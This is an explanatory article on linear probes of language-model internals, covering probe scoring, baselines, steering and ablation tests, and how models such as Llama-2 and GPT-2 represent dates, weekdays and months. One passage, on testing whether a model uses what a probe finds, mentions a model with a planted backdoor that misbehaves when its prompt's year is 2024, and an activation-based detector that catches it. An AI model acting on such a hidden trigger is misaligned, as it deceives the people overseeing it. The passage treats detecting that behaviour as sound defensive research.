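# What linear probes reveal about dates, identities and writing style in language models

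## Linear probes and how to read their scores

A language model is a program that, given the start of a document, assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. Training improves these predictions over an enormous collection of documents. Nobody labels the documents with their year, author or intended reader. Yet a trained model computes long lists of intermediate numbers as it processes a passage, and a very simple classifier can often identify the passage's date, writer or style from those numbers.

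A linear probe is a linear regression or linear classifier that researchers fit to a model's internal activations, without changing the model, to predict an attribute. The attribute is a date, identity or style that belongs to a text, its author or reader, or something the text names, and the model never received it as a label in training. Once someone has run the texts through the model, fitting a probe often takes only a few thousand labelled examples and an ordinary computer. Probe scores are easy to over-interpret. If a probe picks the right author 95 percent of the time, the model might be computing who is writing, or the passages might just be full of giveaway words that a letter-counting program would have found equally well.

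### What a language model computes

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are common words or pieces of rarer ones, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. Nearly all current models are transformers, which revise these vectors in a sequence of layers. Llama 2-7b, a 2023 model from Meta used in many probing studies, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. The vector at one token position and one layer is called an activation.

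Each layer adds something to the vector it receives and passes the sum on. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the step from one layer to the next as

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where Attn stands for attention and MLP for a small feed-forward network, the multilayer perceptron. The running sum $h$ is the residual stream. Since every component only adds to it, the activation at any layer equals the original token vector plus everything that attention and the MLPs have written up to that point. Something written at layer 5 can therefore still be there at layer 20, and a probe may find it there whether or not any component in between has made use of it.

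Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head computes a query for the current position and a key and a value for every position it can attend to. The better a key matches the query, the more of that position's value the head adds to the current residual stream. Some heads, called induction heads, find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. The MLP works on each position separately and seems to do much of the recall of facts. In most current models, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so in a title such as "Queen's Bohemian Rhapsody" only the last token's activation can reflect the whole title.

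After the last layer, the model compares its final vector $f(x)$ for the context $x$ with an output vector $g(y)$ for each token $y$ in the vocabulary, and turns the matches into probabilities:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\left(f(x)\cdot g(y)\right)}{\sum_{y'} \exp\left(f(x)\cdot g(y')\right)}$$

Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce a penalty, which at each token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A model with only this training is called a base model, and it continues a text in the same genre, whether that is a sermon or a forum argument. Developers then use post-training, which starts with supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, to turn the base model into an assistant that answers users.

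### Why prediction rewards inferring the author

None of this training mentions authors or dates. The reason to expect them in the activations anyway is a formula from elementary probability. For any attribute $a$,

$$p(\text{next} \mid \text{context}) = \sum_a p(\text{next} \mid a, \text{context})\; p(a \mid \text{context})$$

The last factor is the probability of each value of the attribute, given the text so far. The factor before it is the probability of the next token if that value were correct. When different authors would continue a text differently, a good forecast has to reflect in some way how likely each author is.

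Suppose a text comes from one of two authors, who are equally likely at first. Where either "while" or "whilst" would fit, author A writes "whilst" 60 percent of the time and author B 20 percent. Each "whilst" is three times as likely under A as under B, so it triples the odds that A wrote the text.

| "Whilst" seen so far | Odds, A to B | Probability of A | Forecast of "whilst" at the next choice |
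|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 3 : 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 9 : 1 | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 27 : 1 | 0.96 | 0.59 |

A "while" at the next choice would halve the odds in favor of A to 13.5 to 1, because its probability is 0.4 under A and 0.8 under B. If A is the author, a forecast that stays at 0.40 has an average penalty of 0.754 per choice. The forecast after three occurrences has an average penalty of 0.673, which to three decimals matches a forecast made knowing the author. The reduction is small for one pair of words, but an author's habits affect many words, and the reductions add up over the whole training corpus.

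The example also hints at why a linear probe should be the right instrument. Multiplying odds is the same as adding logarithms, so each "whilst" adds the same amount, log 3, to the log odds on A. The residual stream is itself a running sum. It would be convenient for the model to keep something like the log odds along a direction in it, and there is some theory to the effect that this happens. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) treats the hidden attributes as yes-or-no variables about which the context carries partial information. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, allow attributes with any number of values and start from a version of the mixture formula above in which the next token depends on the context only through the attributes. They set it equal to the softmax formula for $p(y \mid x)$, take logarithms and solve for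 $f(x)$. The result is that a model trained on next tokens ends up with

$$f(x) \approx A\,[\log p(c \mid x)] + b$$

where $c$ ranges over all combinations of attribute values, $A$ is a fixed matrix and $b$ a constant. Up to a linear map, then, the activation holds the log probabilities of the hidden attributes. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, extend the result from combinations to each attribute separately, which is closer to what a probe for a single attribute needs.

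The theorem assumes that the model predicts perfectly, that the output vectors are varied enough, and that the attribute probabilities don't shift much from one single token to another. The 2026 result also requires the context to leave almost no doubt about the attributes, but a short anonymous passage leaves plenty of doubt about its author. In addition, the theorem concerns the final vector, while many probes read middle layers. The theory therefore makes a linear probe sensible to try first, but it does not predict that a probe for a given attribute will work.

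### Fitting a probe

The procedure starts with texts whose attribute is known. In *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, Modell (2026) gave Llama 2-7b the title and creator's name for each of 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020, and recorded the residual stream at the last token for every layer. The last token is the natural position for a name, but researchers may average the activations over all tokens for a longer passage. The choice between the last token and an average can matter as much as the choice of layer.

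When the attribute is a number, such as a year, the usual probe is ridge regression. With activations $x_i$ and true years $z_i$, it picks the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that minimise

$$\sum_i (z_i - w\cdot x_i - b)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

and once activations and years have their means subtracted there is a direct solution, $w = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^\top z$, where the rows of $X$ are the activations. The penalty $\lambda$ keeps the weights small. Without it, 4,096 weights could fit a few thousand training examples exactly and predict nothing else. The score is R², the share of the variance in the true values that the predictions account for on examples outside the training set:

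$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (z_i - \hat z_i)^2}{\sum_i (z_i - \bar z)^2}$$

R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for guessing the mean every time, and negative for anything worse. For example, if the release years have a standard deviation of 20 years, an R² of 0.75 means a typical error of 10 years.

For classes, such as author A against author B, the usual probe is logistic regression:

$$p(\text{A} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(w\cdot x + b))}$$

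The log odds on A are $w\cdot x + b$, the quantity that grew by log 3 with each "whilst". With more than two classes, the probe has one row of weights per class and applies a softmax to the results. Fitting the probe means minimising the average negative log probability of the correct class, usually with the same penalty on large weights. A cruder method needs no fitting. It subtracts the mean activation of one class from the mean activation of the other and uses the difference as the probe's direction.

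A probe's accuracy should be compared with the accuracy of always guessing the most common class. One probe recognises names of people, places and organisations with 93.5 percent accuracy, but 86 percent of the words in the test are not names, so guessing "not a name" every time would be 86 percent accurate.

Probes should at least be tested on held-out data, but the scores can still mislead in two ways. First, if researchers try all 32 layers and report the best test score, they have used the test set to choose the layer. To avoid this, Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, keeps three separate sets of examples: one for fitting, one for selecting the type of probe and its settings, and one for a single final evaluation. Second, a random split can separate examples that belong together. If passages from one novel appear in both training and test sets, the probe can learn the names of its characters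 and score well without detecting the author's style. Splitting by group prevents this by assigning whole books, authors or topics to either training or testing.

Garg's reanalysis of probes for whether a statement is true shows how much the split between training and test data can affect the scores. On statements that compare two numbers, a classifier that sees only sequences of letters and words reaches 0.97 to 0.99 accuracy without any language model, so a probe that does equally well there shows little about the model. Garg then trained the letter-and-word classifier on the number statements and tested it on statements about Spanish–English translations. Its accuracy fell to 0.49, which is chance level, while the probes on the model's activations still reached 0.97.

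### When a high score misleads

A probe is trained, so if it is flexible enough, it can learn the task on its own. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) illustrates the problem with the task of labelling each word as a noun, verb and so on. If the activation for "walk" identifies the word, a probe can memorise that "walk" goes with "verb" and score well even if the model computes nothing about grammar.

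Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how readily a probe can memorise its task. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same set of 45 parts of speech, and kept that label wherever the word occurred. A probe can only get these labels right by memorising them word by word. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. On activations from ELMo, a 2018 language model built from recurrent networks, a linear probe scored 97.2 percent on real parts of speech and 71.2 percent on the control task. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent. The two were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the larger probe could have reached nearly its whole score by memorising. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 cut its control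 score to 80.6 percent and left its real score at 97.2 percent. Dropout, then the most popular way to limit a probe's complexity, did not reliably improve selectivity.

Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. ELMo's first layer gave slightly better accuracy than its second (97.2 against 96.6) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suspect the first layer simply makes the word's identity easier to read.

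Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, point out that the ideal solver of a control task is a pure memoriser. This makes control tasks an odd comparison for natural language tasks, where the right label can depend on context ("love", for example, can be a noun or a verb). *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where the control task was misleading. A probe that works by prompting the model scored 74.5 percent on it, which made the probe look like the least selective in the comparison, while the paper's other tests found it the most selective. Contrary to the assumption behind control tasks, activations do help predict the random labels, because they encode the word's identity and the labels depend only on that.

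Memorisation is less of a danger for attributes of whole texts, at least with a linear probe and a split by group, because an author the probe has memorised never appears in the test set. Random controls still help show whether a modest score could be luck. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026), which uses differences of class means, runs one control with shuffled labels and another with random directions, and compares its scores with the spread of scores from each.

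A second source of inflated scores is the architecture, because even an untrained network can support good probes. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) compared recurrent networks trained on several tasks with one whose weights were random. When probes were trained on about 50,000 labelled sentences, the random network came within 3 percentage points of the best trained model on parts of speech, and within 8 on a harder task with 1,327 grammatical categories. A random network still preserves information about its input, and Zhang and Bowman suspected that their probes were using it to identify neighbouring words and memorise which combinations went with which label. To test this, they cut the probe's training data to 1 percent, and the random network dropped below every trained model and even below the rule of always choosing a word's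 most common label. They also trained probes to identify a neighbouring word from an activation, and on this task the random network beat all the trained ones.

The trained models had therefore learned something about grammar, but the raw score hardly showed it when data was plentiful. Running the same probe on an untrained copy of the model has been a standard comparison ever since.

A probe can also decode information that the model does not use. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) studied BERT, a 2018 transformer from Google trained to fill in missing words. They fitted a linear probe for a grammatical property and deleted from the activations the directions that the probe relied on. They then fitted a new probe to what was left, and repeated this until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common class. Then they had BERT predict words from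 the remaining activations. Since deleting any directions may do damage, they also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | BERT's word accuracy, untouched (%) | After deleting the property (%) | After deleting random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
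| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 94.0 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Parts of speech matter a lot for BERT's predictions. Phrase boundaries are almost as easy to decode as fine-grained parts of speech, but deleting the information about phrase boundaries did not harm the predictions. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much deleting a property harmed the predictions.

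The finding is slightly less clear-cut than the table suggests. In these runs, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, deleting phrase starts and phrase ends lowered prediction accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for deleting random directions. They also made the deletions after the last layer, so an earlier layer may already have used the information about phrase boundaries and left it in the residual stream.

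### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Researchers use both control tasks and untrained networks to estimate how much of a probe's score comes from something other than the trained model. Garg frames this more generally, with two reference points for each probe.

The floor is the best score that a predictor can reach from some simple description of the input, without the model. For a passage this could be its counts of words and letter sequences. The ceiling is the best score that anyone could reach from the full input. In symbols, with $T$ for the target, $O$ for the simple description and $I$ for the full input,

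$$\text{floor} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(T \mid O)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}, \qquad \text{ceiling} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(T \mid I)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}$$

Each fraction is the share of the variance that remains once one knows $O$ or $I$. No probe can exceed the ceiling, because an activation is a function of the input, so the probe's prediction is too, and no function of the input has a smaller squared error than the average of $T$ given $I$. For facts such as release dates, the ceiling is close to 1 even though the title doesn't contain the date, because the title identifies one song and someone who knew every song could give its date. A model can approach this ceiling only by using knowledge stored in its weights.

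The gap between floor and ceiling is the headroom, and the share of it that a probe recovers is

$$U = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

A probe with an R² of 0.65, a floor of 0.40 and a ceiling of 0.90 has $U = 0.25/0.50 = 0.5$, so it achieves half of the possible improvement over the simple description. With the same R² and ceiling, $U$ would be 0.17 if the floor were 0.60 and negative if it were 0.70.

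A probe can score below its floor, which gives a negative value. Researchers have fitted probes for the state of each square to Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained on move lists of the board game Othello. Garg's floor for these probes takes into account which player placed each disc but ignores all later flips, and it gets 80 percent of the squares right. A linear probe for black, white or empty gets only 74 percent, so it is no evidence that the model tracks flips. When the target is instead whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, a linear probe gets 99 percent, over a floor of 81 percent. The model does track flips, but it represents the discs relative to the player about to move.

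Headroom can shrink because the simple description becomes sufficient, which raises the floor, or because the input no longer reveals the answer, which lowers the ceiling. A rising floor can raise the raw score even if the model adds nothing new, and a falling ceiling can lower it even if the model recovers as large a share of the headroom as before. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several simulated studies, a task that requires estimating how much the studies truly disagree, and probed for the total weight of the evidence. On noisier data the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the recovered share rose from 78 to 82 percent. A high floor can instead make the raw score higher. On scGPT, a model of gene activity in single cells, raw scores of 0.81 and 0.57 on two datasets correspond to similar shares of 57 and 52 percent,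 because the floors are 0.60 and 0.13.

In both simulated and real data, Garg estimates the floor with the same set of learners as the probe score: ridge regression, a small neural network and two versions of boosted decision trees. Garg then uses the one that does best on the selection set. This matters because a floor estimated too low makes the probe look better than it is. The choice of description matters even more, and it is a judgement. Counts of letter sequences set a lower floor than a good classifier of whole sentences. Garg recommends stating the choice before looking at any probe score and, where no single baseline is obviously right, reporting several of increasing strength.

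The ceiling is even harder to determine than the floor. Nobody can compute it for ordinary text, so Garg sets it to 1, which can only make $U$ smaller than it should be. When the floor is very high, as it is for published probes of chatbot users' attributes, the gap between floor and ceiling is so small that comparing the two raw scores directly makes more sense.

### Testing whether the model uses what a probe finds

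A probe that scores well above its floor shows only that the activations correlate with the label. That is enough for some purposes. Barez and colleagues describe a model with a planted backdoor, which behaves normally when the year in its prompt is 2023 and misbehaves when it is 2024. A simple linear detector on the model's activations separated the two cases almost perfectly, and it could serve as an alarm whether or not the model computes with the direction the detector uses. Showing how the model arrives at its output requires an experiment that changes the activations and measures the effect on the output.

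Steering adds a vector to the residual stream during a run:

$$\tilde h = h + \alpha v$$

Here $v$ may be the probe's weight vector or a difference of class means, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. If $v$ stands for "later release date", adding it should make the model give later release dates. Modell added vectors for target years at the last token of a title in Llama 2-7b, and the model's completions shifted towards those years. The effect was strongest around layers 8 and 14 and had vanished by layer 20, although a probe decodes the date about as well in the late layers as in the middle ones. Presumably the later tokens of the prompt had already received the relevant information from the title by then. An intervention at the layer with the best probe score may therefore have no effect.

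A steering direction that works on one kind of prompt may fail on another, and adding a large vector can produce the expected output through a mechanism the model never uses without steering. It helps to check that the rest of the output stays sensible and that a random vector of the same length doesn't have the same effect.

Ablation takes something away. To remove a single probe direction $w$ from an activation, one subtracts the activation's component along it:

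$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h\cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

Elazar and colleagues applied this step repeatedly. Researchers can also ablate a whole component, such as an attention head, by replacing its output with zero or its average. If the model then gets worse at the behaviour in question, and a random ablation of the same size does less harm, the model was relying on what they removed. If nothing changes, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may not use the information or may hold a second copy somewhere else.

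Activation swapping, which the literature mostly calls activation patching, transplants an activation from one run into another. Run the model on a question about the release year of "Bohemian Rhapsody" (1975) and save the part of the activation that lies along the probe's directions. Then run it on the same question about Nirvana's "Smells Like Teen Spirit" (1991), overwrite the corresponding part with the saved one, and see whether the answer moves towards 1975. Barez and colleagues give a measure for the result,

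$$\frac{M_{\text{swapped}} - M_{\text{recipient}}}{M_{\text{donor}} - M_{\text{recipient}}}$$

where $M$ could be the probability of answering 1975. If that probability is 0.62 in the Queen run, 0.02 in the Nirvana run and 0.32 after the swap, the transplanted part carries half of the difference. Both activations come from real runs, which makes a swap less violent than a strong push along a steering vector. Ablation tests whether the model needs the information at that place, and swapping tests whether the information at that place is enough to change the answer.

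A claim that a model represents a text's date, author or reader therefore depends on three tests. A linear probe should be able to decode the attribute in groups of texts that were excluded from its training. Its score should close a fair share of the gap between what the wording alone supports and the maximum score. The model's output should also change in the predicted way when someone steers, ablates or swaps what the probe has found.

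## Dates of people, works and news events

The title "Queen's Bohemian Rhapsody" contains no date, so a probe that reads 1975 from a model's activations at the end of it relies on something the model learned in training. Gurnee and Tegmark's *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), which studied places as well as dates, first claimed that language models hold such dates in a form a linear probe can read. Garg and Modell both reanalysed its data in 2026, and their work shows fairly precisely how much of the original result holds up.

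### Probing Llama-2 for dates

Gurnee and Tegmark compiled three lists of dated items. The first has 37,539 historical figures who died between 1000 BC and AD 2000, with the year of death as the target. The second has 31,321 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020, and the third has 28,389 New York Times headlines from 2010 to 2020. Many titles are too generic to identify a work, so the creator's name comes first, as in "Stephen King's It".

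Gurnee and Tegmark ran every name through the base versions of Llama-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, saved the residual stream at the last token, and fitted a ridge regression at each layer to predict the date. R² climbs through the first half of the layers and then levels off, and it is higher in larger models. The open Pythia models, which were trained on 300 billion tokens compared with Llama-2's 2 trillion, do much worse. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect that the difference in training text is the reason.

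Linear probes on the 70B model predict the release years of entertainment works with an R² of 0.89. If those years have a standard deviation of 20 years, the typical error is about 7 years. The R² for historical figures' death years is 0.83, but these dates span three millennia and are far more spread out. If their standard deviation were 500 years, the typical error would be about 200 years, so a probe could place Dante in roughly the right part of the Middle Ages but could not date him much more precisely.

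Gurnee and Tegmark also tried a more flexible probe, a small neural network with 256 hidden units. It hardly improved any of the date scores, and on headlines with the 7B model it scored 0.47, compared with 0.56 for the linear probe.

### What the spelling gives away

A name can hint at its date. "Blanche of Castile" sounds more medieval than "Carl Sagan", and a headline about "Socially Distanced" pilgrims is almost certainly from 2020. Garg measured how well such hints predict dates by counting the sequences of two to four characters in each name and predicting the date from the counts, using the original study's strings and its split into training and test data.

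| | Historical figures | Entertainment | Headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling floor | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| 95% interval of the floor | 0.59–0.62 | 0.05–0.28 | 0.43–0.47 |
| Probe R², 7B | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| Share recovered, 7B | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.21 |
| Probe R², 70B | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Share recovered, 70B | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.54 |

The share recovered is the probe's gain over the floor divided by the headroom, with the ceiling set to 1. For historical figures and the 7B model, whose unrounded R² is 0.785, that is

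$$\frac{0.785 - 0.60}{1 - 0.60} = \frac{0.185}{0.40} \approx 0.46$$

On the 7B model, the probe has a raw score of 0.79 for both historical figures and entertainment. Spelling alone accounts for most of that score for historical figures but almost none of it for entertainment. The weakest result is for headlines on the 7B model, where the probe achieves only a fifth of the possible improvement over spelling alone.

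The entertainment floor is probably low because Gurnee and Tegmark put all the works of one creator on the same side of the split, either training or test. Under a random split, a character counter would learn to associate "Queen's" with the 1970s from the training set and predict the 1970s for every Queen song in the test set. When all of Queen's songs are in the test set, the counter has no dates to associate with those letters, and the words of a song title say little about its year. The probe is trained on the same split, but it can use what the language model learned about Queen during its own training. Even at the upper end of the floor's wide interval, the 7B model recovers 71 percent of the headroom.

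This doesn't show that the model represents a date for each work, because a model that represented only when each creator was active could also score well. Comparing works by the same creator would distinguish these possibilities, but neither the floor nor the split makes that comparison.

### Holding out whole decades

A probe could predict release years quite well even if the model had one direction for "from the 1960s", an unrelated one for "from the 1970s", and so on. The probe could weight these directions by their dates. The order of the decades would then exist only in the probe, which would have learned it from the labels.

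To check for this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes on data that left out a block of time, which was a century for historical figures, a decade for entertainment and a year for headlines. They then tested each probe on the missing block and measured its proximity error. If the probe dates a 1975 song to 1979, the proximity error for that song is the share of works whose predicted dates are less than four years from 1975. Random guessing gives 0.5.

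With the 70B model, the error for entertainment rose from 0.105 to 0.122 when the decade being tested was left out of the probe's training data. The error rose from 0.115 to 0.119 for historical figures and from 0.182 to 0.200 for headlines. In the same test on places, leaving out a country more than doubled the error on the world map, from 0.071 to 0.164. So the evidence for a timeline is better than the evidence for a map. Gurnee and Tegmark still consider the question open, because a model could have many overlapping period features that don't follow decade boundaries, and a probe could interpolate between them.

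Leaving a type of work, such as books or films, out of the training data hurt more, raising the entertainment error from 0.159 to 0.271. The predicted order stayed mostly right, so the problem seems to be an offset caused by the different average dates of songs, films and books in the data.

The researchers also changed the prompt. Asking for the release date before giving the title made almost no difference, which suggests that the model retrieves the date even when the prompt doesn't ask for it. That makes sense because the date could be relevant to whatever text comes next. Writing names in capitals lowered the probes' scores, and putting ten random tokens before the name lowered them surprisingly far. For headlines, reading the activation at an added full stop instead of the last word improved the scores notably, presumably because the model summarizes the sentence there.

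### Time neurons

These results don't show that the model uses the dates. To look for evidence that it does, Gurnee and Tegmark examined neurons, the individual units of the MLP layers. Each neuron reads from one direction in the residual stream and writes to another, and they searched for neurons whose directions nearly match the probe's. One neuron in layer 19 of the 7B model has a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of the entertainment works, although nobody trained it to track them.

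They then gave the model prompts that name a work and its creator and end with "was written in 19", and held this neuron at a series of fixed values. The predicted decade changed with the value. They used nine other neurons from the same layer as a comparison.

The ablation results are harder to interpret. Gurnee and Tegmark set a neuron to zero, ran the model on Wikipedia text and listed the ten places where its next-token prediction worsened most. For the layer 19 neuron, only two of the ten tokens are digits of a year. For another time neuron, in layer 18, none are. Most are the beginnings of album or song titles, often after a sentence about a single from the early 1990s. Information about the era would help a model predict a title, so this is consistent with the model using these neurons to represent time. But a list of the ten worst cases doesn't show how much a neuron affects predictions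 on average.

### The Manifold Probe

An ordinary probe looks for one function of the date, the year itself. Modell's Manifold Probe learns which functions of the date can be read from the activations, which might include "close to 1985" or "from either end of the period". A manifold is a curve, a surface or a higher-dimensional equivalent, and for a single quantity such as time it is a curve.

For works with activations $x_i$ and release dates $z_i$, the probe looks for a smooth function $f$, weights $w$ and a constant $b$ that together minimise

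$$\sum_i \left(f(z_i) - w\cdot x_i - b\right)^2 + \lambda_w \lVert w\rVert^2 + \lambda_f \int f''(z)^2\,dz$$

The last term penalises functions that wiggle. $f$ must have mean 0 and variance 1 over the training works, since otherwise $f = 0$ would be a perfect but useless solution.

The fitting alternates between two regressions. It starts with some function $f$ and fits a ridge regression that predicts $f(z_i)$ from the activations. Then it keeps that regression fixed, fits a new smooth function of the date to the regression's predictions, and rescales the function to variance 1. It repeats these two steps until nothing changes, then starts again to find another function that is uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Modell continued until new functions no longer predicted anything on held-out works.

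A second stage finds where in the activation each function sits. It regresses the activations on $f_k(z)$, which gives a direction $u_k$ for each function, and adds everything up:

$$\phi(z) = u_1 f_1(z) + \dots + u_d f_d(z)$$

As $z$ runs from 1950 to 2020, $\phi(z)$ traces a curve through activation space, with one point for every date.

Modell fitted the probe to Llama 2-7b's activations for half of a set of 29,503 entertainment works and tested it on the other half. The function that the activations support best is close to the plain year, and its R² is about the same as the ordinary probe's at every layer. The plain year was therefore the right single target for the ordinary probe, but the activations also predict several other functions of the year on held-out works, which that probe missed. When the top five functions are rotated so that each is close to zero over as much of the period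 as possible, they separate the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s, with R² between 0.34 and 0.44 at layer 16. The activations therefore contain decade signals as well as a running date, and a single bending curve can produce both.

In the steering test mentioned in the previous section, Modell took 1,400 held-out works, 200 from each decade, and added $100\,\phi(z)$ at the last token of the title, for each of 70 target years at each of the 32 layers. Modell measured success by the probability the model assigned to years within two years of the target. A random perturbation could not have moved the completions towards each target in turn.

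The test has several weaknesses. Both the success of steering and the best layer for it depend heavily on the target year. Steering towards the 1950s often stopped the model from answering with a year. The size of the steering vector is also a concern, because Modell added a hundred times $\phi(z)$, which is constructed to estimate what the date itself contributes to an activation.

The derivation also assumes that a work's release date is independent of everything else the activation encodes. But genre is correlated with release date, since styles like disco and grunge are concentrated in particular decades, so part of the curve may reflect genre.

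### A timeline in GPT-2 without date labels

All these probes need a list of correct dates. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large stock of fixed directions, using only a few at a time:

$$h \approx b + \sum_j a_j d_j, \qquad a_j \ge 0, \text{ nearly all } a_j = 0$$

The directions $d_j$ are the same for every input, while the strengths $a_j$ change from token to token. Training typically minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the strengths. Each direction with its strength is called a feature, and researchers interpret it by examining the tokens where it is strongest.

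*Calendar feature geometry in GPT-2 layer 8 residual stream* applied this to GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, with autoencoders of 768 to 98,304 features. The smallest autoencoder had a single feature for all days of the week. The largest had one for each day and three more that responded to any day. Goodfire's *Can SAEs capture neural geometry* calls the extreme case "shattering", where every point on a curve gets its own feature. The opposite extreme is "compact capture", where a few features together act as coordinates for the whole curve.

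The features for years were less clear-cut than those for weekdays. Only the largest autoencoders had more than a few features for single years, and most year features covered a range. To find a timeline, the study took the directions $d_j$ of all these year features and used principal component analysis to find their two main axes of variation. On the plane these axes define, the year features lie in chronological order around the centre. A feature's angle gives its date, and its distance from the centre shows roughly how specifically it is about years. The study then projected features unrelated to calendar years onto the same plane and read off their angles. A feature for Saddam Hussein came before those for Barack Obama and Mitt Romney, which came before one for Donald Trump.

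Some placements are odd, such as "medieval" and "fascism" at about the same date and "knight" much earlier. The researchers suggest that the angle may partly reflect when a word was most common in print. They also chose by hand which features to label, give no overall accuracy, and don't test whether GPT-2 uses the timeline. Still, the procedure used no dates as targets, so a probe can't have learned the chronological order from labels.

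### Weekdays and months in circles

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues found weekdays and months arranged in circles in the activations of GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. A circle keeps December next to January, whereas a timeline would put them at opposite ends. Using sparse autoencoders, the researchers grouped features with similar directions into clusters and rebuilt the models' activations from one cluster at a time. The weekdays lay in order around a circle in one cluster, and the months did the same in another. A position on a circle takes two numbers, and neither means much alone, so the researchers treat each circle as one two-dimensional feature.

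They also moved the activation along the ring while Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B answered questions that require counting forward from a day or month, and the answers changed as predicted. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) used questions such as "What is four months after January?" to compare distances along the curve of activations with the corresponding distances between the models' output probabilities. The two correlated strongly.

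Finding a ring doesn't show how the model calculates. *Manifold Pretraining Engineering* (2026) cites a result by Feucht and colleagues that models can answer questions like "What is four months after October?" with their ordinary base-10 addition. A model could add 10 and 4 to get 14, then convert 14 to February.

*Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) disputes the ring itself for Llama-3.1-8B. Part of its evidence comes from sentences that leave the day uncertain, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." There are 6,720 of these sentences, covering every pair of days and five degrees of confidence, from always the one day to always the other. If the model moved along a ring, a sentence split between Monday and Wednesday should produce an activation near Tuesday. If it mixed the two days, the activation should lie on the straight line between them, inside the ring.

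### Reading a date off a curve

Circles for months and curves for years may have a common and rather simple origin. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, studied word embeddings, which assign one fixed vector to each word based only on which words occur near each other. On Wikipedia, how often two months appear together depends mostly on how far apart they are in the year. Karkada and colleagues prove that the embedding of a month at position $x$ in the yearly cycle, scaled to run from −1 to 1, must then be proportional to

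$$\left(a_1\cos \pi x,\; a_1 \sin \pi x,\; a_2 \cos 2\pi x,\; a_2 \sin 2\pi x,\; \dots\right), \qquad a_n = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2\pi^2 n^2}}$$

where $\sigma$ says how slowly co-occurrence fades with distance. The first two coordinates trace a circle, and the later ones add smaller and faster ripples. Years don't wrap around, so they get an open curve, again with ripples. The predicted shapes match both the word embeddings and the activations of large language models.

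The months still form a circle even if one deletes every co-occurrence of two months from the statistics, because other words also vary with the season. "Ski" occurs more often with December than with August, "beach" occurs more often with August, and a handful of such words is enough to put the months back in order.

The date probes' results are somewhat less surprising because a method that only counts neighbouring words also produces a timeline of year words. Gurnee and Tegmark saw their results as evidence that language models have the basic ingredients of a world model. The large share recovered for entertainment matters to that claim because word counts don't so easily explain a date for each of thousands of songs and books.

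The formula also helps to pin down what "linear" means here. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the coordinates, and a weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line:

$$x = \frac{2}{\pi}\left(\sin \pi x - \tfrac{1}{2}\sin 2\pi x + \tfrac{1}{3}\sin 3\pi x - \dots\right)$$

R² is $6/\pi^2$, or 0.61, with the first wave alone, 0.83 with three waves and 0.94 with ten. Karkada and colleagues confirmed that a probe's error falls about as predicted when it can use more waves, using Wikipedia embeddings of years.

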